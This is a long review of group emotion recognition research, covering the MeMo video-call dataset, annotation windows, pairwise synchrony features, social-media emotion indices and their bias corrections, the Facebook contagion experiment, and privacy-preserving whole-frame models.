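A film audience appears in the data for 20 minutes, but most group video datasets consist of short clips that annotators labelled one at a time. Suppose four clips from a meeting show calm discussion, a quarrel, silence and laughter. A system that treats clips independently would give each clip the same label whatever order they came in, so it would treat the silence after the quarrel like any other quiet moment.

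Separate clips also hide how members influence one another. A five-second clip can show one person smiling back at another, but an hour-long meeting whose mood slowly worsens would appear as hundreds of unrelated labels. Psychologists expect a group's emotion to affect what its members feel next. Prabhu and colleagues draw on Hareli and Rafaeli's model of this process, in which emotions converge through contagion or diverge through reactivity. In reactivity, someone responds to an emotion with a different one. For example, people might gasp at a colleague's sad story. Each response then influences the next.

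### Thirty-five meetings about the pandemic

Prabhu and colleagues built a dataset that includes this history from MeMo, a collection of 45 video calls recorded in 2021. In these calls, 15 groups of three to six strangers each met three times over two weeks to discuss their experiences of COVID-19. A professional facilitator guided each call, and the calls lasted about 42 minutes on average. Fifty-three people aged 18 to 76 took part.

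The researchers dropped nine calls because one facilitator dominated them. That should leave 36 calls, but they used 35 and didn't explain the difference.

Eight organisational psychology students labelled the recordings, with at least five labelling each one. They watched each whole call once to rate arousal and once to rate valence, both from 1 to 9. The team chose a short video clip from the calls as an example of every point on the scale. The annotators treated the facilitator as an ordinary member.

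During training, the annotators discussed how to combine the members' expressions into one group rating. This helps agreement but affects what the ratings can prove. Prabhu and colleagues define group emotion as the amalgamation of members' expressed emotions, so their labels already reflect how the annotators combined those emotions. They don't specify what rule, if any, the annotators agreed on.

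Raters agreed moderately about a group's emotion, with a kappa of 0.41 for arousal and 0.58 for valence. In a comparison dataset of individual speakers, kappa was 0.50 for arousal and 0.54 for valence. Judging a whole group was therefore about as reliable as judging one person.

The final label gives more weight to annotators who tend to agree with the others:

label = sum of [annotator's reliability × annotator's rating] / sum of reliabilities

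An annotator's reliability is their average correlation with the other annotators on that recording, with negative values set to zero. If annotators with reliabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 give ratings of 5, 6 and 9, the weighted label is 6.0, while the plain average is 6.7. Weighting reduces the effect of careless annotators, but it would also reduce the effect of one who noticed something the others missed.

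Emotion in the calls was fairly mild. Average valence was 4.84 with a standard deviation of 0.90, so most ratings fell between 4 and 6. The researchers suggest that strangers hold back strong emotion because of professional norms, and caution that their results may not apply to teams who work together every day.

### How long is a moment?

The annotators first used 20-second windows, as Mou's studies of film audiences had. Four of the students labelled three calls this way and found that the group's emotion changed too fast for windows of that length. After two rounds of revision, they agreed on 15 seconds and thought that shorter windows would add nothing. Prabhu and colleagues argue that a group's emotion changes more slowly than an individual's because one member must express something before others can respond.

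This is a reasonable way to choose, but it is weak evidence that 15 seconds is right. The same few people who did the labelling made the decision by discussion, and the paper doesn't compare agreement or lost detail at different lengths. Other researchers have chosen very different windows:

| Window | Used by | Labels for an average MeMo call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Iwata and colleagues, for groups of three | 2,495 |
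| 5 seconds | Kumar and colleagues, for separate YouTube clips | 499 |
| 10 seconds | Mou and colleagues, for individual viewers | 250 |
| 15 seconds | Prabhu and colleagues, for whole groups | 166 |
| 20 seconds | Mou and colleagues, for individual viewers | 125 |
| 2 minutes | Barsade, for group contagion | 21 |

Research on individual emotion has gone as low as ten milliseconds.

A long window dilutes short events. Suppose a group at a valence of 5 laughs for six seconds at a valence of 8. If annotators averaged over time, a 15-second window containing the laugh would get 6.2, while a two-minute window would get 5.15, barely above the level without the laugh.

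Short windows take far more work, and small differences in timing count as disagreement, as with Iwata's one-second labels. Some emotions also take time to become visible. Bota and colleagues used 20-second windows partly because, in work they cite, an emotional response lasts 0.5 to 4 seconds but the resulting changes in body signals take 3 to 15 seconds.

The right window length depends on the use. A tool that flags when a discussion turns hostile needs windows of seconds, while a study of whether a team's mood improves over an hour could use windows of minutes. Researchers could compare lengths directly by merging Iwata's one-second labels into windows of 5, 15, 60 and 120 seconds, then measuring how much of the variation remains and how much agreement improves.

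### Measuring whether two people move together

MeMo's audio is separated by speaker, and Prabhu and colleagues cropped the group video to show each person separately, which let them measure how pairs of people move together. They used the pitch, loudness, speech rate and tone of each voice, along with head position and the activity of individual facial muscles, such as the one that pulls up the corners of the mouth. From these, they calculated two kinds of feature for each pair.

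Synchrony features measure whether two signals rise and fall together. The simplest is ordinary correlation. Lagged correlation shifts one signal in time to find the best match with the other, so it can detect that one person smiles two seconds after another. The shift is also a feature, and it may indicate who leads and who follows.

Convergence features show whether two signals are getting closer. One of them compares the two halves of a window:

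global convergence = sum of squared differences in the first half − sum of squared differences in the second half

If two people's loudness differs by 3 units at each of two points in the first half and by 1 unit at each of two points in the second, subtracting the second half's squared differences from the first half's gives (9 + 9) − (1 + 1) = 16. A positive result means their loudness has become more similar.

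Two people can be in perfect synchrony without converging, as when a loud speaker and a quiet one both get louder by the same amount. They can also converge without synchrony, as when one person calms down while the other stays calm.

A group of three has three pairs and a group of six has 15, so the researchers summarised the pairs by their average, spread, median, minimum, maximum and range. This gives every group the same number of features, but it doesn't show which members were in step with each other.

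### A graph with a memory

To keep that information, Prabhu and colleagues also trained a graph attention network. Each participant is a node that receives messages from the others, much as in the network of faces and objects by Guo and colleagues. But here the weight of each message depends on both the sender and the receiver, so messages between two members who react strongly to each other can count more. The network pads smaller groups with empty, unlinked nodes.

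After three rounds of messages, an LSTM carries information from one 15-second window to the next. The model outputs a number for arousal or valence. The test set was 20% of the data, or about seven calls, and shared no participants with the training set. The table shows CCCs with sound and video combined. The top two rows come from a 2024 preprint of the paper and show results for models without memory.

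| Method | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of each member's signals | 0.293 | 0.332 |
| The same, plus synchrony and convergence of pairs | 0.416 | 0.431 |
| Handcrafted features, as compared with the graph network in the 2025 paper | 0.396 | 0.447 |
| Graph attention network with memory | 0.410 or 0.420 | 0.508 |

Adding the pair features improved the results considerably, but probably by slightly less than the rise in average CCC from 0.313 to 0.445 mentioned earlier, because the two scores in the second row average 0.424, not 0.445. Some of the improvement may also have come from the model's size, since it had about 175,000 parameters with the pair features and 33,000 without them.

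The graph network's gain is noticeable only for valence, and even that gain of 0.06 is uncertain because the comparison used about seven test calls and no repeated runs. For arousal, the 2025 paper gives the network's score as 0.420 in one passage and 0.410 in another. Both are practically the same as the 0.416 that handcrafted features had already reached in Prabhu and colleagues' preprint.

Prabhu and colleagues report that memory improved predictions, most consistently for the graph network. They see this as evidence that their model captures the top-down influence of the group on its members. A simpler explanation is that emotion changes slowly. If valence was 6 in the last window, 6 is a good guess for this one, so memory can improve predictions even if nobody influences anybody. The annotators' habits may also help, since someone who has just typed a 6 may be inclined to type it again.

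A better test would compare the LSTM with a plain moving average of the network's outputs. To show that the group influences its members, researchers would also need an emotion label for each member. They could then check whether the group's earlier emotion predicts a member's next emotion better than that member's own earlier emotion does.

### Do groups converge at intense moments?

Prabhu and colleagues based their finding that members' signals diverge at neutral moments and converge at extreme ones on a curve fitted to each feature:

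feature = *a* × rating² + *b* × rating + *c*

A curve that peaks in the middle means the feature is highest at neutral ratings. For features that measure the spread among members, this suggests divergence. The values in the next table are calculated from the preprint's rounded coefficients. The voice feature is the first of the tone measures, and the smile feature tracks the muscle that raises the corners of the mouth.

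| Group rating | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the voice feature, by arousal | 118 | 244 | 283 | 234 | 97 |
| Spread of the voice feature, by valence | 265 | 286 | 275 | 233 | 159 |
| Correlation of smiles, by arousal | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of smiles, by valence | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

Only the top row closely fits the claim. For valence, members' smiles are no more synchronized at the unhappiest end of the scale than in the middle, but they are far more synchronized at the happy end, as one would expect when people laugh together. The researchers also note that convergence is stronger for positive than for negative emotion, and this finding is better supported.

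The statistical tests suggest the same thing. Of the 34 trends in the preprint, 18 passed a lenient threshold (p ≤ 0.10), many more than expected by chance. But these tests check for a steady rise or fall across the scale, not a curve with a turning point. The curves explain at most 18.5% of the variation in any feature, and often only 2% or 3%. The ends of the curves also depend on very few windows, since a valence of 8 is about 3.5 standard deviations above the average.

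Some convergence at the extremes is unavoidable on a scale with limits. If a group's rating is the average of its members' emotions on a 1 to 9 scale, then

largest possible spread = √[(9 − average) × (average − 1)]

On a scale from 1 to 9, if members' emotions average 5, their standard deviation can be anything from 0 to 4. At an average of 8 it can't exceed 2.6, and at 9 everyone must be at 9. A group can be neutral because its members are calm or because their emotions cancel out, but it can be ecstatic only if nearly everyone is. This pattern would hold even if members never influenced one another. The finding is therefore what one would expect if annotators were averaging, and it provides little evidence of contagion.

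### Attention weights as evidence

Prabhu and colleagues also cite the graph network's attention weights as evidence. At intense moments, a few pairs had much higher weights than the rest, and everyone belonged to at least one such pair. At neutral moments, all the weights were low and similar. The average weight was also higher for positive than for negative emotion.

These weights are weak evidence of convergence. The researchers say a high weight may reflect either convergent or divergent behaviour between two people, so it can't show that they were becoming more alike. The weight measures how much a pair matters to the network's prediction, and the network learned to predict the same ratings that the researchers later plotted the weights against. A network could simply use large weights to produce extreme outputs. The two analyses agree, but they are less independent than they look because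 both start from the same faces, voices and labels.

Fake groups would provide a stronger check, as they do for pseudosynchrony. Researchers could combine participants from different calls, each recorded during an equally intense moment, and run the trained network on them. If the weights between pairs stayed high, they would reflect how expressive each person was, but if they dropped, the network would have detected something that happens only between people reacting to each other.

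## Reading group emotion from social media posts

When people are in a room together, it is hard to tell emotional contagion from a shared reaction to the same film or joke. People on social media also react to one another and to the same events, but millions of them do so in writing, and every post is dated. Veltmeijer and colleagues include these messages as data for group emotion recognition, alongside pictures, video and sound. Social media sites also supplied the photo and video datasets, but this section is about text. The "group" here may be a newspaper's readers, a county or a whole country.

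### From posts to an index

The usual method has four steps:

1. Choose a population, such as Twitter users whose profiles place them in Britain.
2. Collect their posts and drop accounts that probably don't belong to individuals, such as companies.
3. Score each post for emotion.
4. Aggregate the scores by day, week or place.

The result is an index, a series of numbers that should rise and fall with the population's emotion. *Modeling public mood and emotion* (2009) describes an early index, built by scoring Twitter posts from August to December 2008 on six dimensions of mood, and compares it with events such as an election and a fall in the stock market.

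Methods differ mostly in step 3. The oldest approach counts words from a list. The most common list, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), contains words that experts sorted into categories such as positive emotion, anxiety and sadness. Word counting takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it scores "not happy" as happy. A trained classifier learns from posts that people have labelled, so it can use the whole sentence. A large language model needs no special training, only an instruction. *SURGE* (2026), a collection of social media reactions to events, uses the model Qwen3-32B to label each post "positive", "neutral" or "negative". The labels become +1, 0 and −1, and an average over tens to hundreds of posts gives one point on the curve.

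### Why a million posts can still give the wrong answer

Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are angry, and a classifier finds 80% of the angry posts but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 80 angry posts and 90 others, so more than half the posts it flags aren't angry. It puts the share of angry posts at 17% instead of 10%.

The typical random error of the reported share is

random error = √[share × (1 − share) / number of posts]

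| Posts scored | Average reported share | Typical random error | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 3.8 points | 10% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 0.4 points | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 17% | 0.04 points | 10% |

Using more posts makes the estimate more stable but doesn't correct its bias. *SURGE* justifies its labels partly by arguing that aggregation dilutes errors on single posts. That is true of errors that fall equally in both directions, but aggregation doesn't remove the seven extra points here.

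As with faces in one dim photograph, the mistakes may not be independent. If thousands of people quote the same song lyric, the classifier misreads all of them in the same way. When errors correlate with one another at *r*, the posts are worth

effective number = number of posts / [1 + (number of posts − 1) × *r*]

With a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 posts are worth about 99 independent ones.

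Researchers who use word lists often justify aggregation by citing correlations. *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025) argues that word lists, though worse than neural models on single texts, are good enough for comparing sources or following change over time. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) cites a finding by Teodorescu and Mohammad that with windows of 100 or more posts, emotion curves from word lists correlate at 0.9 or more with those from human labels.

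An ordinary correlation does not measure bias, though. If true anger goes from 10% to 20% to 30%, the classifier above reports 17%, 24% and 31%. These estimates correlate perfectly with the true values, but the first is seven points too high and the 20-point rise appears as 14 points. Such errors may be acceptable for judging whether this week was angrier than last week, but not for estimating how many people are angry.

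### Undoing the classifier's mistakes

If the error rates are known, simple algebra removes the bias:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, which matches the true 10%. Statisticians call this correction the adjusted count. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings in language models, credits it to Forman (2008) and uses it to adjust an automated judge's counts.

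The correction matters most for rare emotions. If only 1% of posts were angry, the same classifier would label 10.7% as angry, and nearly all of those would be false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about language models used to find rule-breaking posts.

The correction requires measured error rates, and small mistakes in them have large effects. Checking 100 calm posts by hand would leave the 10% false alarm rate uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The corrected share of anger would be 17% with a false alarm rate of 4%, and under 2% with a rate of 16%.

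Error rates can also change from one day or group to the next. Suppose football fans spend a day posting that their team "destroyed" its rivals, and the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 15% while real anger stays at 10%. The uncorrected index rises from 17% to 21.5%, a false increase of 4.5 points. If the index is corrected with the old error rates, it rises from 10% to 16.4%, a larger false increase of 6.4 points.

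Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, found this problem in real data, though for appeals to values such as security rather than for emotion. They compared party manifestos with news articles, using expert labels for 14,569 sentences as the reference. Counts corrected for classifier error got the overall totals about right but made the differences between manifestos and news 2.6 to 3.9 times too large. The classifier produced more false positives in manifestos, and the correction did not account for this, so it enlarged the error. Labelling some documents from every group and correcting each group separately worked much better, finding 86% of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49% for simple counts. About 20 labelled documents per group were enough to beat simple counts on the clearest differences. For an emotion index, the equivalent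 would be to label a small sample of posts from every week or region instead of validating the classifier only once.

### Language models as counters

Language models have their own biases. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), three small open models labelled tweets that people had already labelled. People classed 67.5% of the tweets about abortion as opposed to it, but the models classed 27.9%, 43.9% and 43.9% that way, mostly because they marked opposed tweets as neutral. Changing the instructions did not reliably help, and telling one model to be safe and fair made its estimate worse.

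Of the tweets tested for hate speech, 43.0% were hateful. Mistral's estimate was 75.2% and Qwen's was 70.6%. Zephyr's estimate was exactly 43.0%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and a true share of 20%, its estimate would be about 33%.

These models have only seven billion parameters and are far behind the best ones available in 2026, so the sizes of these errors probably don't carry over to newer models. Yeste and Rosso found similar errors with Gemma-2-9B, another small model. It overcounted values by 61% to 86% with example-based prompts and undercounted them by 54% after extra training. Because the same model can overcount or undercount depending on its setup, changing models or prompts halfway through a study could create a false trend in emotion.

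### Checking an index against surveys

Surveys, unlike the labels on photographs, record what people report about their own feelings. A few research teams have used surveys to test whether an index built from social media posts tracks those feelings.

*Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2021) compared a survey of readers of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* with the emotion expressed in posts on the newspaper's forum. For 20 days in November 2020, a box under its online articles asked readers whether they had a good or bad feeling about the previous day, and readers answered 268,128 times. The forum index combined LIWC with a German classifier and subtracted negative emotion from positive. The correlation between this index and the daily share of good answers was 0.93.

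Twenty days is very little data, and the index used three-day windows, so neighbouring days share many posts. Two slow trends can also match by chance. The comparison of daily changes is therefore more convincing, and in it the index still explained about 70% of the variation.

The team then repeated the analysis on tweets under a preregistered plan, and the correlation fell to 0.63. It rose to 0.90 after they included accounts with more followers and shifted the Twitter data by a day, reasoning that news takes longer to reach Twitter's wider audience. Neither change was in the preregistered plan, so 0.63 is a better guide to what a new study should expect.

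Garcia, Pellert and colleagues (2021), in *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large*, compared 1.5 billion tweets from Britain with a weekly YouGov survey of about 2,000 people there. They tested their method on data up to October 2020, then registered a prediction that it would keep working until June 2021. The table gives the correlations.

| Survey answer | Method | Past data | Prediction period |
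|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | Classifier | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | Word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | Classifier | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | Word list | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | Classifier | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Sadness estimates held up well, but fear estimates did not, probably because the past data include the enormous spike in fear at the start of the pandemic, which almost any method would detect. The list of positive words was useless for measuring happiness. On the Austrian forum, the negative list failed instead (a correlation of 0.03), which Pellert and colleagues attribute to Austrian dialect that the list doesn't contain. A method that works for one emotion, language or platform can therefore fail for another, and only a survey can show whether it works.

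Garcia and colleagues point out that two weekly American polls of support for Joe Biden correlated at only 0.66, so a tweet index agrees with a survey about as well as surveys agree with each other. I think this comparison makes the index look better than it is. Voting intentions usually change little from week to week, so most of the variation in the polls is noise, while fear in 2020 changed enormously.

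The worst failure came when researchers compared places instead of dates. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.73 million Gallup survey responses from 1,208 US counties. Counties that used more of LIWC's positive words were less satisfied with life (*r* = −0.21). Another popular word list gave an even more negative correlation (*r* = −0.27).

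Three very common words, "lol", "love" and "good", were largely responsible for the error. They made up about a quarter of all the positive words, and people used them more in poorer and less happy counties. Removing them changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to +0.13. Collecting more tweets would not have fixed the error, because it came from regional habits of speech. A habit that stays the same over time does little harm when researchers compare weeks within one country, but it distorts a comparison between Mississippi and Minnesota.

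A model trained directly on the counties' survey results did far better, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.64. But it may partly measure prosperity rather than expressed emotion. Jaidka and colleagues note that people who are better off write more often about "taxes" and "mortgages", and that controlling for income and education weakened most of the links between language and well-being.

The same study provides good evidence that aggregation works when the errors are mostly random. Among 2,321 Facebook users, the trained models' scores correlated with individual well-being at less than 0.25, but the correlations were larger for whole counties.

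### Asking a model that has absorbed a week of tweets

Every method so far scores posts one at a time and adds up the results. Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, skip the scoring of single posts. They collected 13.6 million tweets by 21,576 British users and then, for each of 35 weeks around the start of the pandemic:

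1. trained a small set of extra weights for the language model Llama 3 on that week's tweets, so that the model learned to continue text the way people were writing that week
2. gave the model YouGov's question about mood over the past week
3. recorded how probable the model found each answer, such as "happy" or "scared"

The curves for scared, sad, happy, frustrated, bored and energetic followed the survey closely. The curve for optimistic had a strong negative correlation with the survey. An ordinary tweet classifier's curve for optimistic also moved opposite to the survey, which suggests that people express optimism differently on Twitter and in surveys. The classifier did slightly better on the four emotions that both methods covered, but the new method needs no labelled posts, so researchers can ask about any emotion. Its probabilities are only comparable over time for the same emotion,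 because a higher probability for "happy" than for "sad" may just reflect the text Llama 3 originally learned from.

Ahnert and colleagues trained their model on 11 mixtures of labelled tweets, from all happy to all sad. The probability of the answer "happy" rose almost in a straight line with the share of happy tweets. The model did not score tweets individually and could in principle have picked up something about the collection as a whole, but it behaved much like a program that counts happy tweets. The test mixed unrelated tweets, so it can't rule out that the group emotion in a real conversation differs from a sum.

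### Who posts, how often, and who stays silent

An index can score every post correctly and still give the wrong figure for the population. Suppose 1,000 people each post once and 20% of them are angry, while 50 other accounts post 20 angry messages each. Of the 2,000 posts, 1,200 (60%) are angry. If the software first averages each account's posts and then averages the accounts, the figure is 24%. The arithmetic is the same whether the 50 accounts are bots or people.

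Giorgi and colleagues (2018), in *The Remarkable Benefit of User-Level Aggregation for Lexical-based Population-Level Predictions*, found that averaging by user before averaging by US county raised the correlation with life satisfaction from 0.37 to 0.47, without changing how they processed the words. The World Happiness Report (2023) treats the move from pooled random tweets to person-level averages as a new generation of the method.

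Posters also differ from the population. Men wrote 63.9% of the British tweets whose author's gender Garcia and colleagues could identify, so they calculated the index for men and women separately and averaged the two. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (2019) gives the general version:

estimate for a county = (1 / number of users) × sum over users of [weight × user's score]

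People from groups that are under-represented on the platform get a weight above 1. If men make up 64% of the users but half the population, each man gets a weight of about 0.78 and each woman about 1.39. In Jaidka's study, reweighting by age, gender, income and education changed the correlations by less than 0.10.

Weighting by age and gender can't help if people who don't post feel differently from posters of the same age and gender. The Austrian results are encouraging because the forum's posts followed readers' moods even though the survey was open to every reader, including those without a forum account. Garcia and colleagues suggest one reason: people often write about the feelings of others. British tweets were 75% more likely to mention a third person if they contained a word for sadness. When a user writes that her father is frightened, his fear counts toward the index even if he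 has never used Twitter.

Garcia and colleagues excluded accounts with fewer than 100 followers and accounts that Twitter had suspended, which removes many bots. But *Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* notes that emotion also passes between bots and people, so deleting a bot's angry posts does not remove the replies of people it made angry.

Changes in posting habits can also look like changes in mood. *Quantifying Collective Emotions* (2025) describes a Japanese index of seven moods, all of which are generally higher on Mondays and lowest at the weekend. Vigour and depression would not normally rise together, so a more likely explanation is that people use the platform differently on working days.

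### When opposed camps cancel out

On the night of a cup final, half a city's posts may be ecstatic and half furious. An index that subtracts negative posts from positive ones gives zero, as it would on a day when people feel little emotion. Averaging the emotions of a divided group around a table loses the same information, but a platform has many more topics that split people into camps.

The simple fix is to publish the positive and negative shares separately. On the night of the final they would be 50% and 50%, and on the Tuesday perhaps 5% and 5%. But this works only if the model recognises strong feeling, and Kotte's models tended to label strong opinions as neutral. If a model labelled 40% of each camp's posts as neutral, the result for the final would be 30% positive, 30% negative and 40% neutral, and the city would look much calmer than it was. Kotte measured this for opinions on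 abortion, so it is an open question whether models do the same with emotion.

Even accurate shares of posts expressing each emotion don't show whether each camp consists of the same people all week or whether the camps are talking to each other. To find out, researchers would need to link posts to users and users to one another, as with emotional subgroups in photographs.

### The Facebook experiment

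The best-known evidence that emotion spreads through posts is an experiment Facebook ran on its own users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed for one week in January 2012. For some users, the software hid between 10% and 90% of friends' posts that contained a positive word from LIWC, and for others it hid posts with a negative word. Each condition had a control group whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts.

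| Feed had fewer | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | −0.1 points (*d* = 0.02) | +0.04 points (*d* = 0.001) |
| Negative posts | +0.06 points (*d* = 0.008) | −0.07 points (*d* = 0.02) |

The points are percentages of all the words a person wrote, and *d* is the difference in standard deviations. All four effects are in the direction that contagion predicts, and with so many people they are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are tiny. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so a drop of 0.1 points, or one word in a thousand, would mean one fewer positive word every five weeks. Kramer and colleagues argue that at Facebook's size, even *d* = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

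People whose feeds showed fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall. This may matter more than the contagion for anyone building an index of group emotion, because what people see affects how much they post, and therefore who is in the sample.

It is less certain that anyone's feelings changed. The experiment measured words, and in Jaidka's sample of Facebook users, a later version of the same positive word list barely correlated with people's well-being (0.04). Users might just have matched the tone of their feed. Kramer and colleagues argue that mimicry alone can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive ones. That is a fair point, though people matching the tone of a more cheerful feed might also write more positive posts.

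The ethical criticism was about consent, because nobody told the users about the experiment or let them opt out. The researchers relied on Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts when opening an account. Cornell University, where two of them worked or studied, decided that its review board had no jurisdiction because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Five weeks after the paper appeared in print, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on human research, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

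Other researchers have looked for contagion without altering anyone's feed. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, objected that such manipulation has unknown consequences for users. Instead, they observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week and compared what users saw and wrote with a statistical model that discounts other influences. Rain changes what people post on Facebook, and Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that it also changes the posts of their friends in cities where it isn't raining. This is strong evidence of influence, because rain in one city can hardly affect people in a dry one except through their friends where it is raining.

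If feeds influence what people write, a platform can shift an emotion index by changing how it ranks posts, even when nothing else in the world has changed. The shift might be only a tenth of a point, but an index built on millions of posts is precise enough to show it.

### Are the users of a platform a group?

Huang and colleagues define a group as people who share an objective and interact over some period. The regulars on a newspaper forum might qualify, but all the Twitter users in a US county or in Britain don't, because most of them will never read one another's posts.

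Psychologists' work on group-level emotion allows a looser view, in which members of a group can share an emotion without having met. In questionnaires by Smith and colleagues, students reported the emotions they felt as Americans or as Democrats, although they had met almost none of the other members. A nation's posts after a terrorist attack or a World Cup win could contain such emotion. But the software doesn't separate it from private emotion, and an index adds the two together.

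The surveys don't separate the two either. YouGov asks people how they have felt in the past week and reports the percentages, so the index is checked against a total of individual answers. A high correlation is good evidence that posts can stand in for that total, at least for some emotions and over time. It can't show whether a country has an emotion beyond the total, because the survey doesn't ask about one. A pollster could ask half the panel how they have felt and the other half how they have felt as Britons, as Smith and colleagues did with their students. If the index followed the second half's answers more closely in weeks of national news, the posts would reflect something that an ordinary mood survey misses.

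## Reading the group without reading any person

An emotion index scores each post and then combines the scores, and most video systems do the same with faces. Petrova, Vaufreydaz and Dessus (2020) object to this on privacy grounds in *Group-Level Emotion Recognition Using a Unimodal Privacy-Safe Non-Individual Approach*, because the system has to examine every person even if the user sees only the group's score. They ask whether a network could estimate the mood of a whole scene without detecting faces or tracking bodies.

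For their Teaching Lab project, the researchers plan a classroom with cameras and microphones that would summarise the atmosphere of a lesson, so that teacher trainers could discuss it with new teachers afterwards. They do not intend the system to monitor individual students.

### Whole frames only

Petrova and colleagues started with 13 standard image networks and trained each one further on frames from VGAF, the collection of YouTube videos with three-class labels. Accuracy on the validation set ranged from 43.6% to 52.4%. They took the best network, VGG-19, added some layers, and averaged its scores over the frames of each video.

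VGAF is small, so they also generated artificial pictures. A program pasted one to nine cut-out faces with posed expressions onto a random background, such as a kitchen, a tower or a classroom. The background was unrelated to the label, so the network could learn to predict the label only from the faces. The program labelled each picture with the most common emotion among its faces, or as neutral if there was a tie. A picture with three delighted faces and three furious ones would be labelled neutral.

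A system designed to avoid reading individuals therefore learned partly from a rule that computes a group's emotion from its members' emotions. The network never received those emotions as inputs, but the program had already used them to choose the label.

The finished system classified 59.1% of the VGAF test set correctly and came eleventh out of 19 entries in the 2020 EmotiW contest. The winner scored 76.9%. Petrova's system did best on negative groups (75%) and worst on neutral ones (47%).

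Petrova and colleagues then made heat maps for three pictures to see which parts had influenced the network. It had relied on both people in the neutral picture and on only some of the people in the positive one. In the negative picture, it had relied on storefronts and made little use of most of the people. They had hoped the network would learn to use faces and ignore backgrounds, and they concluded that it had not. Three pictures are a small sample, but the negative one suggests that a network that does not read individuals can also fail to read the people at all.

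### A stronger network, with sound

Augusma, Vaufreydaz and Letué (2023), in *Multimodal Group Emotion Recognition In-the-wild Using Privacy-Compliant Features*, kept the same restriction and reached 75.1% on the VGAF test set, which won the 2023 contest. Augusma (2026), in *Multimodal Group Emotion Recognition In-the-wild towards a privacy-safe non-individual approach*, a doctoral thesis, describes how the system works:

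1. It takes 5 or 75 frames from a five-second clip and shrinks each whole frame to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. A vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another, turns each frame into a list of numbers. This network had already learned from about two billion captioned images.
3. A second network processes the mixed soundtrack in picture form.
4. For each stretch of sound, the system takes a weighted average of the frame descriptions, giving more weight to frames that match the sound.
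5. It combines the results over time and outputs a label.

For step 5, Augusma tried both a plain average and attention weights. Augusma computed the weights with the formula that Gupta and colleagues used for faces, but assigned one to each frame.

The team also extended the artificial pictures to video. Three to nine faces drift across a fixed background, and up to a tenth of each face may be covered. Unlike in the pictures, all the faces in a clip show the same class of emotion.

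The table shows the accuracy of several versions. The 2020 winner, by Liu and colleagues, is the one that used individual features.

| Version | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Artificial clips only | 60.1% | 54.2% |
| Real and artificial video | 79.2% | 74.7% |
| Real and artificial video, with sound | 78.7% | 75.1% |
| 2020 winner | 74.3% | 76.9% |

The best whole-frame version classified 13 fewer of the 756 test clips correctly than the 2020 winner, a gap that chance could easily produce. Adding sound raised the number of correct clips by three. The whole-frame versions scored about four points lower on the test clips than on the validation clips, probably in part because Augusma had compared dozens of settings on the validation clips.

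### What near-equal accuracy shows

The result shows that software without an explicit list of members' emotions can match outsiders' labels about as well as a good face-based system. It is weaker evidence that such a list adds nothing, because the two systems are three years apart and the later one started from a much more powerful image network. Comparing Augusma's system with and without a face stream would be fairer.

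Faces may still matter, since whole frames, like the input to any scene stream, include them. A network could estimate each person's expression internally and average the estimates without reporting them. The training encouraged something like this. The artificial clips were useful only for learning how expressions relate to labels, and adding them raised validation accuracy from 74.2% to 79.2% in one version. The gain was only one point in the version with attention weights, so its size is uncertain.

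The row for artificial clips shows that a network trained only on pasted faces drifting over random rooms classified 54% of real test clips correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. In each of its training clips, all the faces showed the same emotion.

Blurring the faces in the VGAF clips would show how much the network depends on faces. Petrova and colleagues mention a 2018 contest entry that gave one stream pictures with blurred faces so that it would learn only from the scene.

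The system that Kumar and colleagues built for GAViD also works without detecting faces. It processes ten whole frames, the sound and a written description of the clip. It scored 63.2% on the test clips, where always answering "positive" would score about 51%. But every GAViD clip had to show clearly detectable faces, so this result is little evidence of how well the system would work on distant crowds, where a method that needs no faces would be most useful.

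### Putting the outlines back

The research group's next system brings back some information about individuals. Augusma, Vaufreydaz and Letué (2026), in *Variational Encoder--Multi-Decoder (VE-MD) for Privacy-by-functional-design (Group) Emotion Recognition*, trained a network to predict the group's emotion and to draw the outlines of the bodies and faces in the picture, both from the same whole frame.

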